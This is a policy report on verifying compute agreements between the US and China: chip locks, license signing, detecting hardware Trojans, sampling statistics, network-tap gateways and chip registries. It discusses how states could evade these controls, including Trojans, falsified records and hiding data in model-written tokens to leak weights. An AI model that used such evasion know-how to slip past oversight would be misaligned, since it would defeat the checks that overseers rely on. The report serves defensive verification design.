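If the blocs cannot agree on one guarantee processor, they could use two built to the same specification, one made by an American company and the other by a Chinese company. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock down if their outputs differed. If the American processor had a backdoor that allowed a forbidden training run, the Chinese processor would still block the run. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the pair, unless they expected the United States and China to collude.

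Every Nvidia server would contain Chinese security chips and every Ascend server American ones, probably on the circuit board. TSMC and SMIC could keep their production lines closed to inspectors, but Nvidia and Huawei would have to reveal how their chips exchange data with the board. Each bloc would also want inspectors at the other's board factories to check that its security chips were properly connected.

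The arrangement would also make each bloc depend on the other for processors. If each AI chip needs one pair, each bloc would have to supply 7.4 million processors a year, based on Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026. China would give up some of the independence it has been building, and Nvidia would depend on a Chinese supplier. Either government could slow the other's new data centers by delaying shipments, unless both kept large stockpiles.

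Two processors in series guard well against a rule-breaker but badly against a saboteur, because either processor can halt the AI chip by giving a different answer. A mismatch does not show which processor is at fault. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, which would tolerate one faulty or hostile processor, but the third would have to come from a manufacturer that both blocs trust.

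The circuit that compares the outputs also needs physical protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs. They think the extra cost would be bearable if, for example, security rose from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost.

### Building the enclosure for the other side

In the fourth approach, a Chinese company would build the enclosures for Nvidia's chips and an American company would build those for Ascend chips. Each company would have good reason to make its enclosures hard to open, because a weak one would hurt its own country. If the enclosure around an Ascend were easy to open, for example, China could tamper with the lock inside.

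The builder might still leave a weakness that only it knows about. But the builder's agents would have to reach the enclosure to exploit that weakness, and the owner can keep them out of its data centers. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the tamper sensors and the circuit that disables the chip are also entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely.

Nobody can isolate a guarantee processor in this way, because it has to receive licenses and updates from outside. Suppose an American company made the guarantee processors for the Ascends and hid a flaw in the part that reads licenses. A license that looked normal to Chinese reviewers could then contain a serial number that makes the processor throttle the chip. The builder's incentives are also worse, because it wants its rival's chips tightly controlled and would benefit from a processor that is secretly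 too strict. Aarne and Petrie therefore think cross-building could suit enclosures but probably not guarantee processors.

Their argument does not rule out every risk from the enclosures. A hidden timer or an oversensitive sensor could destroy a chip without an outside signal, so owners would have to take apart a sample of the enclosures before trusting the rest.

Workers would fit the enclosures at the board or server factory, with inspectors from the builder's side watching them seal each one. An enclosure has to let heat out, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A Chinese manufacturer would therefore need the dimensions and cooling requirements of Nvidia's next board well before launch, and Huawei would have to give an American company the same information about the next Ascend. An enclosure around a whole rack would require less detail, since some rack dimensions are public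 standards. But a broken chip inside it would be harder to replace, and an attacker who opened one enclosure would reach many chips.

The approaches can be combined, and Aarne and Petrie think different ones will probably suit different components. For these two supply chains, the least intrusive combination is probably a guarantee processor that is jointly designed and made on an older process. Server factories would install it inside a cross-built enclosure, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter TSMC's or SMIC's advanced production lines. But both fabs would still make dies without locks, so each side would need another way to make sure that every die received one.

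### Who has to sign

The approvers set a lock's rules, and whether the lock obeys them depends on its design. In the basic system that Aarne and Petrie propose, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and the factory puts their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. A new version of the rules takes effect only if every approver signs it.

Requiring unanimity prevents either Washington or Beijing from rewriting the rules to use the lock against the other. It also slows the adoption of new rules and limits their strictness to what the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

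The main alternative is a vote, in which a new version needs k signatures out of n, so n − k + 1 refusals block it. With seven votes and a threshold of five, three refusals are enough. If China had only one of the seven votes, the other members could pass a rule that slowed down Ascend chips in particular. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and they suggest that smaller states could share a seat as a single approver. Petrie and Aarne would let a smaller majority adjust a number within an agreed range but require a larger one to change the whole system.

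Every version also expires, since an owner could otherwise ignore new rules by never installing them. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example, but suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that approvers can fix mistakes quickly, and longer periods once the system is stable. A short period puts new rules into force sooner but gives the two governments less time to settle an argument before the first chips stop working.

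### When one bloc refuses to renew

Suppose the current version expires on April 1, and in March China announces that it will not sign another until the United States relaxes its export controls. What happens next depends on the renewal rule. The table also covers the case where China has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips.

| Renewal rule | What stops on April 1 | What stops if China has freed its own chips |
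|---|---|---|
| All approvers must sign, with no extensions | All locked chips in both blocs | Only the American bloc's chips |
| Any one approver can extend the current version | Nothing, and the old rules continue | Nothing, but only the American bloc still obeys the rules |
| Two of three approvers can extend | Nothing if the third approver sides with the United States; otherwise all locked chips | Nothing if the third approver sides with the United States; otherwise only the American bloc's chips |
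| No extension, but a basic level of computing is always allowed | Large training runs and other restricted work in both blocs | Restricted work in the American bloc only |
| Each bloc licenses the other's chips | The American bloc's chips, and China's if the United States retaliates | The American bloc's chips, and retaliation has no effect |

Under strict unanimity, carrying out its threat would hurt China too, because its own locked chips would stop on the same day. But that is true only as long as China's locks work. If Chinese engineers had found a flaw in the firmware and kept it secret, Beijing could refuse to sign, wait for April 1 and keep computing. American engineers would only then start trying to break into their own chips, through enclosures built to destroy the chip if anyone tries. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous, because a state that had already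 gained an advantage by escaping the rules could double it by shutting down everyone else.

A large enough stock of Ascend chips that never had locks would protect China from the effects of its own refusal as well as breaking the locks would. Even if neither side cheats, shutting down both sides' chips would take far more computing power from the United States than from China.

Extensions are the obvious remedy, but with only two approvers, a majority rule still requires both to agree. The United States would need either the right to extend alone or a third approver. China would examine the candidates closely, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are all American partners. If the third approver sided with the United States, the two could also refuse an extension and make demands of China.

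An approver that can extend a version alone has an opportunity to cheat. For example, both governments could sign a stricter version in January, and the United States could then secretly sign an extension of the old one and install it in a hidden data center. The chips there would have no way to detect that a newer version exists.

Aarne and Petrie offer two partial solutions. Chips could prove which version they are running and refuse to go back to an earlier one, but an owner could claim that some chips were lost in shipping and cannot report. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two versions for the same period. The details of the second solution still need research.

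Solo extensions also weaken a reciprocal lock in a more basic way. If the United States can always renew its own chips, China can block new rules by refusing to sign, but it cannot stop any American chips. The same is true of an operating license that needs a signature from any one of several states. Such a license protects well against blackmail, because all of those states would have to refuse to sign before a chip stopped. But it also removes the leverage that makes a reciprocal lock useful to the state that is behind, since protecting each government from the other's veto weakens both vetoes.

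One compromise would be to always allow a basic level of computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting clusters too small to be dangerous, as long as their outside connections are too slow for them to join a larger cluster. Approvers could also sign particular models as safe, so that a hospital could keep using one during any dispute. Most chips that run finished models might then never need a license, and refusing a license would mainly affect the development of new models.

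Major states would probably still not accept an indefinite halt to their most advanced research. The approvers also could not force owners to repair the basic level later, even if someone found a loophole in it or an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

A license could also set how fast a chip may run. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call very hypothetical, of two states adjusting the maximum performance of each other's chips in small steps. China might cut American chips to 95%, the United States might do the same to Chinese chips, and the two could bargain before any chips stopped working.

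Early renewal can help under any of these rules. For voluntary commitments that expire, Petrie and colleagues propose renewing well before the end date, so that a refusal gives the other side some warning. If approvers had to sign each three-month version a month early, a refusal by China would be clear by March 1.

### Keys that have to last for years

Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements for licenses. If the United States issues licenses for its own chips while China watches, the United States can leave the agreement at any time with all its chips working. If China issues them, the United States would lose a lot by leaving, but China gains power over American data centers. In the third arrangement, several parties share the power to sign, each with its own private key. If all of them must sign and five keys are kept at five sites, a missile or fire that destroyed any one site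 could end all future licenses, just as a refusal to sign could.

Backup copies would reduce that danger but give spies more places to look, and spies would have a very strong incentive to steal a key. If American intelligence copied the key with which China licenses American chips, the United States could issue its own licenses, and China might not find out until it refused to sign a license and the chips kept running.

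Some designs hardwire the public keys into the chip's circuit. This prevents a malicious update from replacing a key, but it also means nobody can replace the key if the private key leaks. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If the successor takes two years to arrive, the key has to stay secure for up to six years, and longer if the chips go on to run finished models.

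Approvers could instead allow updates to change the keys, which would also let them admit new members. But if every approver had to sign such an update, a state whose key had been stolen would need its rival's consent to replace it, and the rival might have stolen it. A common compromise in computer security is to hardwire one key, keep its private half offline, and use it only to authorize working keys that expire. A state could then replace a stolen working key by itself.

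Guarding a key doesn't help if someone can forge its signatures. A state that could do this secretly could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so Petrie and Aarne recommend a scheme that resists quantum attacks. One candidate is the American standard ML-DSA, which some systems already use to sign software, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

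In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured-lattice problem that ML-DSA relies on. The attack is far from practical, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards, but the result is a good reason not to hardwire a single scheme for years. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, recommends using the highest practical security level, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one quick to replace.

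A chip lock could follow this advice by requiring two signatures on every license, one from ML-DSA and one from a scheme built on hash functions, such as SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. Hash-based signatures are larger, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but the size hardly matters for a file that a chip receives once a week. But NIST standardized both schemes and also published the standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG, so China might insist that one of the signatures use a Chinese scheme.

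## Checking a lock on a chip the other side made

If China put locks on its Ascend chips, American inspectors would have to decide whether the locks were genuine. The simplest test is to let a license run out and see whether the chip stops. This would catch a missing or broken lock, but a chip could pass every time and still contain a hidden circuit that turns the lock off when Beijing sends a secret signal.

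Engineers call such a hidden change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a Trojan can lie dormant until triggered, so ordinary testing may never reveal it, and that no software update can remove it.

According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), quick electrical tests give almost no assurance against a skilled attacker who leaves the chip's normal behavior intact. X-ray imaging and taking a chip apart give strong evidence, but they are slow and cost too much to use on every chip. The paper proposes automatically measuring each device's power use and fully examining only the suspicious ones.

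### Comparing the chip with its design

To trust a lock, an inspector has to know that its design contains no backdoor, that the finished silicon matches the design, and that the lock controls the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes how a state might check each of these when it trusts neither the designer nor the factory.

After checking the design with outside experts and mathematical proofs, reviewers would compare it with the layout, the map of shapes that the factory prints. They could run the layout software again, but designing a modern chip can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Or they could reconstruct the circuit from the layout, as companies already do in disputes over stolen designs.

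Technicians compare the layout with the silicon by removing the chip's layers one by one and photographing each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies of a chip, each to a different layer, and scanning them all at once. Technicians could save more time by scanning only the lock.

But the lock could be a decoy. An Ascend might contain a perfect copy of the agreed guarantee processor that has no control over the parts that do the computing, so inspectors would also have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip. A chip normally reports which firmware it is running, but malicious firmware could falsely report that it is the approved version, so inspectors might also need to image the memory that holds the first code the chip runs.

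Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment that shows how well imaging can work. The researchers had four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes, and the design files for each. They could not alter the finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files, and the others looked for mismatches without knowing where the changes were. The team took several thousand microscope images of the chips' lowest layers and used software to compare the images with the files.

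The software found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of circuits. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build a chip. At that rate, a guarantee processor with a million cells would produce about 330 false alarms, which a team could check by hand, but a main die with a billion cells would produce more than 330,000.

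Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better method and found every altered cell, including the three that the first team had missed. But all four chips used some cells that do different jobs and look the same in the images. These look-alikes were most common on the 28-nanometer chip. Sharper images of the same kind might not help, because the resemblance comes mainly from the cells themselves. Other imaging methods could tell some look-alikes apart, but imaging a whole die that way would be expensive. Designers can avoid the look-alikes at little cost, and a lock agreement could require them to.

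Both teams assumed a limited attacker who can only replace one standard cell with another. A malicious factory could do much more, and Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defense exists against an unrestricted attacker. American inspectors would have to assume a nearly unrestricted attacker at SMIC, because Beijing could order the whole company to cooperate. Ascend chips also have much finer features than the smallest chip in the experiment.

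Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the ways to attack and protect a chip from design through manufacturing, and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. An attacker could add a Trojan through a block of circuitry licensed from another company, during manufacturing, or by swapping a die at the packaging plant, and each of these calls for different checks. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral organizations, with the strictest for chips where an attack would do the most harm. The lock on an AI chip would presumably belong in the strictest group, but Washington and Beijing would have to find an organization that both consider neutral.

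Some researchers doubt that even layered checks would be enough. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya advises states to distrust any processor they did not make themselves, even after inspecting it. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states can both trust, but Cankaya writes that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One system from this field analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes.

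A processor that checks licenses has to do more than that, but it is far simpler than an AI chip. Evidence from imaging and arms control suggests that states could inspect a small, separate lock fairly well but could hardly inspect a whole Ascend or Nvidia die at all.

### Watching production

Inspectors who watch production can catch some changes that imaging would miss. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of both blocs in the factory, and they want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor. The factory would send processors to randomly chosen test sites in sealed packages, so an attacker could not steer an altered batch to a site it controls. Customers would also receive a random selection. The organizers would invite intelligence agencies to try to sneak altered processors through and reward those that succeeded.

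Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version of this would probably make production harder to attack than chips already in use. That is plausible for a dedicated factory making one simple security chip. It is less convincing for a die that SMIC makes under Beijing's authority, because random delivery to customers would give little protection. If altered Ascends went to ten different Chinese companies, the government could collect them afterwards.

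Random delivery between the two blocs would be more useful. If a joint factory supplied guarantee processors to Nvidia and Huawei at random, many altered ones would go to Nvidia. American engineers could take them apart, and might also be able to use any secret method of unlocking the chips.

### How many chips to test

High-resolution imaging normally destroys the chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods can avoid this but either need a particle accelerator or produce less detailed images. Inspectors would therefore have to test a random sample and estimate the chance that they missed an altered chip.

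Suppose they test a share p of all chips and a state has secretly altered n of them. Each altered chip has a 1 − p chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie give a sample of one in 1,000 as an example. The table shows the chance that this sample would catch at least one altered chip for different values of n, and what those n chips could do if each ran at an H100's peak speed.

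| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one | Time for the altered chips to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 116 days |
| 3,000 | 95% | 39 days |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 12 days |

A small number of altered chips would probably escape detection, but they would need years to reach the AI Act's threshold for a high-impact model. If a state altered enough chips to reach it in a few weeks, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. An intermediate number is more worrying. With 1,000 altered chips, a state would have better than a one-in-three chance of escaping detection and could reach the threshold in about four months.

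Whether a state would take that chance depends on the penalty. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography for attackers who want to stay hidden, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Even a 10% chance of detection might be too high for a state that would lose the whole agreement if caught.

The losses would be bearable. Based on Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026, sampling one in 1,000 chips would use up about 1,500 Ascends and 5,900 Nvidia chips a year. To reduce the work, Aarne and Petrie propose doing the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, on only part of the sample. But if technicians imaged only a tenth of the sampled chips, the chance that imaging would catch at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63% to about 10%.

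The formula also assumes that testing an altered chip always reveals the alteration. If it did so only half the time, independently for each chip, the 63% would fall to 39%. In practice, the results would not be independent, because an attacker would probably put the same Trojan in every altered chip. If the images could not show that Trojan, imaging more chips would not help.

Sampling would matter less if the attacker changed the mask, because every chip printed from it would have the same change, and one good examination could find it. To alter only a few chips, a factory would need a second mask or a way to swap dies during packaging, and observers there might notice either.

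The same number of tests would give China less assurance than the US. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random tests with no bad results give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of chips are altered, regardless of how many chips exist. In 2026, 0.1% would be 1,500 Ascends or 5,900 Nvidia chips, and the Nvidia chips are also much faster. To rule out more than 1,500 altered Nvidia chips with the same confidence, China would need nearly 12,000 tests.

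Even a positive result could start an argument. Suppose American technicians dissolve an Ascend chip layer by layer and report that their images show a Trojan. China could reply that the technicians faked the images, or that the difference was an ordinary manufacturing defect. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, discusses the risk of disputed evidence and false accusations. Its suggestions include registering batches of chips in advance and using public random numbers to choose the samples, so neither side can pick chips that suit it. The organizers could also plant altered chips among the samples to test whether the inspectors find them and report them honestly.

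The two governments would also need to agree on what happens after an unclear result. Cankaya warns that a cheater could dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, while a state that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The draft recommends extensive trials to learn what normal errors look like, then a fixed series of steps in which the owner discloses more and more until both sides can tell an error from an attack.

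### Chips already in use

Even if a chip's lock works perfectly when the chip leaves the factory, someone could disable it later in a data center. Inspectors would therefore have to visit data centers, choose chips at random, and check that each is the one the factory delivered and that nobody has opened it.

Many chips already carry an identifier that would help with the first check. The factory burns a unique code into each die by blowing tiny fuses. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that TSMC very probably has the code and a record for every AI chip it has made. An inspector could read the code from a chip in an American data center and look it up in TSMC's records.

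For the second check, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, lists cameras, seals that show tampering, and possibly digital reports from the chips themselves. The report estimates that chips with such protection are one to five years away. These measures help identify a violator but do not prevent tampering, so they need some form of enforcement.

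Aarne and Petrie add rules for when tampering is easiest. Each lock would record when its chip was off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. Broken chips would go to a trusted site for destruction, because otherwise an owner could report several hundred working chips as broken and take its time opening them.

Data-center owners would worry that inspectors might steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspections offer a partial answer, because representatives of the inspected state accompany the inspectors at all times.

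### What Chinese and American inspectors could see

Chinese inspectors of Nvidia chips would have more independent evidence than American inspectors of Ascends, because a third party, TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia claimed to have 50,000 locked chips in a data center, Chinese inspectors could ask to compare the codes on them with TSMC's records. American inspectors would have to rely on SMIC's records for most Ascends, although TSMC should have records of the Ascend dies it made. Cankaya considers TSMC's records useful because neither the United States nor China has to trust the other to keep them, but Beijing may not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral.

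TSMC's independence gives less protection against Trojans. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the design files could change them before manufacturing, and the factory would then print the change as a normal part of the chip. Washington could therefore plant a Trojan in Nvidia's chips without anyone at TSMC knowing. Beijing could do the same with chips made at SMIC, or involve the factory directly.

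China could also get chips to examine more easily than the United States could. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, and Chinese companies already own many of them, so Chinese laboratories could take some apart without asking anyone. Few Ascends reach foreign buyers. However, a chip bought on the open market reveals little about the chips in a secret American government data center. To get a fair sample, China would have to choose chips from the places where a cheater would use them.

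Nvidia's newest chips are harder to image than SMIC-made chips because TSMC packs transistors more densely, and finer features have so far made changes harder to find. American inspectors checking Huawei's Ascends might need a separate reference layout for each factory's version, since some Ascends contain TSMC dies and others SMIC dies.

Nvidia also has more secrets to lose, since the images that reveal a Trojan would also show Chinese engineers the rest of the chip's layout. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it appears, because thieves have reportedly already stolen many leading AI chip designs, but Nvidia would probably still not want to reveal its next design.

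A separate guarantee processor would remove most of these differences, because both sides could inspect the same simple chip. Inspectors would still have to check its connections to two very different AI chips, and each side would know its own chip much better than the other side's inspectors did.

### Monitoring chips from outside

A state that can't trust a chip can still measure what goes in and out of it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI work, of which only the first relies on the AI chip itself:

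1. Security features inside AI chips keep signed records of what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy data that travels between chips or servers.
3. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations by their own methods.

Features inside the chip could give the most detailed information, but they have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying firmware. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacturing, so a serious one could force owners to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

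The last three layers need less new technology and could start sooner. An engineer who helped put a Trojan in the Ascend, for instance, might reveal it. But if only a few loyal people knew about it, the Trojan could stay secret for years.

The taps and sensors are separate devices that a state could add to existing data centers. With taps, the owner first declares what its chips have been doing, such as answering customers' questions with a particular model. The tap records a random sample of the data passing between machines. Inspectors then repeat small parts of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the results with the recorded data.

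The data would contain trade secrets and private conversations, so the inspectors could not take it home. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing it on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting state would supply and operate the machines to ensure that the results were correct. The owner would control the cluster's outside connections and watch the staff so that only the agreed results left the building.

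Inspectors can use power sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and declares enough work to keep 6,000 of them busy. If the power readings suggest that 9,000 are busy, about 3,000 chips' worth of work is missing from the declaration. Inspectors can also look for declared jobs that take longer than they should, or for power patterns that don't fit the kind of work declared.

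But inspectors first have to know how fast the work should run. A cheating owner could secretly use some of the chips' capacity for other work and blame the extra power use on poor software. That excuse would be more believable for Ascends, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's and American inspectors would have less experience with the chips. Huawei could also understate the chip's speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones or working out its speed from images of its circuits, which would raise some of the same problems as inspecting the chip.

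The monitoring devices also need inspection, since a tap could hide equipment for spying or sabotage, but they can be much simpler than an AI chip. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes a tap that only collects evidence and leaves the complicated analysis to another machine, so the tap's logic could be simple enough to inspect physically. Baker and colleagues still expect a determined state to get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

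### A gateway without a shared processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, describes a design that does not need a processor both sides trust. A gateway sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world and computes a hash of the data that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash.

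Suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data center. The United States receives only the hashes, and China stores the original data. Months later, the United States can choose some hashes at random and require China to enter the matching data into a secure group of computers, which repeats and checks the work. China cannot substitute invented data, because the hash would not match.

China would have to worry that an American processor in the gateway might send secrets out along with the hashes. An optical splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibers fused together, therefore gives China a copy of everything the processor sends. China computes the hashes itself and checks that they match. A Chinese device then forwards the hashes on a fixed schedule, so the American processor cannot hide a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the American processor check that the Chinese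 device has not changed the hashes.

The United States would have the opposite worry, that China might hide the results of secret work in its ordinary internet traffic. Some fields in a data packet can vary without affecting the message, such as some of the numbers that identify a connection. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a secret value before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two values to produce the random numbers, so neither side can control them.

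The United States could check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.999^3200 is about 0.96. The number of checks needed stays the same however much data passes through the gateway. The same arithmetic applies to altered chips, but checking a record takes only computing time and destroys nothing, so inspectors can check thousands. Even so, false records covering 0.1% of the work in a data center with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 100 chips.

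The design's most important assumption is that all communication with the outside world passes through the gateway. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden cables, radio transmitters and signals sent along the power lines. China would also have to keep the original data for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the data center mainly runs finished language models for customers, and they leave finding secret data centers to other methods.

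The gateway also cannot prevent secret work inside the building, though it makes the results harder to get out. China could train a forbidden model there and then try to smuggle it past the gateway, or leave the model inside and send out only short answers. Cankaya expects that inspectors would need taps on the much faster connections inside the cluster to detect the training itself, or a monitored perimeter around all the chips used for it.

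The biggest remaining leak is the text the models write. When inspectors repeat a calculation, tiny rounding differences can lead to a different word, so the inspectors have to accept some mismatches. A cheater could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or piece of a word). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the data center in under three days.

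That is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the cheater controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues hope to prevent most of the leak by making the calculations exactly repeatable. DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed, so Chinese data centers may be able to meet such a requirement.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Many of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges use taps to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that remove hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing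 a small team of engineers for a few months. People would then need to test it by trying to defeat it.

Taps, power sensors and the gateway verify how a data center uses its chips, but they do not lock the chips. If China disconnected the gateway, the hashes would stop arriving, which would warn the United States, but the chips would keep working.

Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small set of the owner's chips issues the licenses and the other state monitors all communication with those chips. China would license its own Ascend chips, and the United States could see every license but not refuse any. This would help show how many chips were running without giving either state power over the other's data centers.

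Outside monitoring could also help test real locks. Inspectors could let the licenses for a few randomly chosen racks of Ascends expire and watch the power meters to see whether the chips stopped. Regular tests would expose locks that had failed or that the owner had removed, but not a Trojan that Beijing planned to activate only on the day it left the agreement.

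## Finding chips made or kept without locks

Inspectors can only test the chips they know about. If China put genuine locks on every Ascend it declared but kept 50,000 unlocked ones in an undeclared building, no test of the declared chips would reveal the others. The United States could hide Nvidia chips in the same way. Either state could make unlocked chips after the agreement started, or hold back some of the millions that already exist.

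Koopmanschap and Barten think existing chips are the harder problem. In their view, inspectors can track new chips because so few companies make them, while hidden data centers get harder to find as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Their reasoning about new chips applies much better to TSMC than to SMIC. Almost everyone who keeps records of an Ascend's production answers to Beijing, so American inspectors would have to observe much of that production themselves.

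### Declarations and a chip registry

The search would start with each side declaring which chips it has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed rules for such declarations. The draft treaty is much stricter than a lock agreement because it would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, but a lock agreement could use the same kind of chip registry.

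Within 120 days, each state would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing its location, the type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. The state would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need around two years to perform 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would depend on national authorities to search sales records and question the technicians who build data centers. That could work when a company is hiding chips from its government, but not when the government itself is hiding them.

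### What the Epoch AI count covers

Each side would compare the other's declaration with outside estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million have named owners, 1.12 million are in the category "China" and 3.36 million belong to others.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives these numbers in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. 100,000 H100-equivalents could be about 43,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips or 200,000 Ascend 950DTs. Inspectors count serial numbers, so a declaration would have to give the number of each model.

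The 3.36 million are not necessarily hidden. According to Epoch AI, their owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The Chinese figure is less informative than it seems because it groups all Chinese companies together.

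It also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Older chips and consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out, add more uncertainty.

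The worldwide total may be slightly too high. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated both the "other" category and the total by about 1 million. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures may predate the correction. If so, the "other" category falls to about 2.4 million.

The count is also out of date. It is close to the 20 million H100-equivalents that *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives for sales through 2025, and Nvidia is expected to produce more than that in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026.

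Epoch AI has also begun to estimate where chips are, using customs and production data. It finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The Chinese share is almost twice the 5.5% in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and smuggling could explain much of the difference.

None of these estimates could replace a registry. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to particular data centers, although it looked only for the largest data centers. Many chips are also in transit at any time. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 4 million of those H100-equivalents were not yet running at the end of 2025. A state could explain missing chips as late deliveries, at least for a while.

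### From wafer to data center

To catch new unlocked chips, inspectors would compare what enters each stage of production with what leaves it. The table follows a batch of Ascend chips from SMIC and a batch of Nvidia chips from TSMC, and lists the records that would expose a diversion at each stage.

| Step | Ascend batch | Nvidia batch |
|---|---|---|
| Printing wafers | SMIC's wafer log, compared with its purchases of blank wafers and the use of its lithography machines | TSMC's wafer log, compared with Nvidia's orders and payments |
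| Testing dies | SMIC's test result for each die, compared with a count of the rejects | TSMC's test results and the code in each die |
| Supplying memory | CXMT's shipments and Huawei's remaining foreign stock | Shipments from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and customs records |
| Packaging | The packaging firm's count of dies received, chips finished and chips scrapped | The same count at TSMC |
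| Building servers | Chips received, compared with locks installed and boards shipped | The same records at server makers in several countries |
| Shipping | Transfer notices and delivery receipts | Export filings, customs records and delivery receipts |
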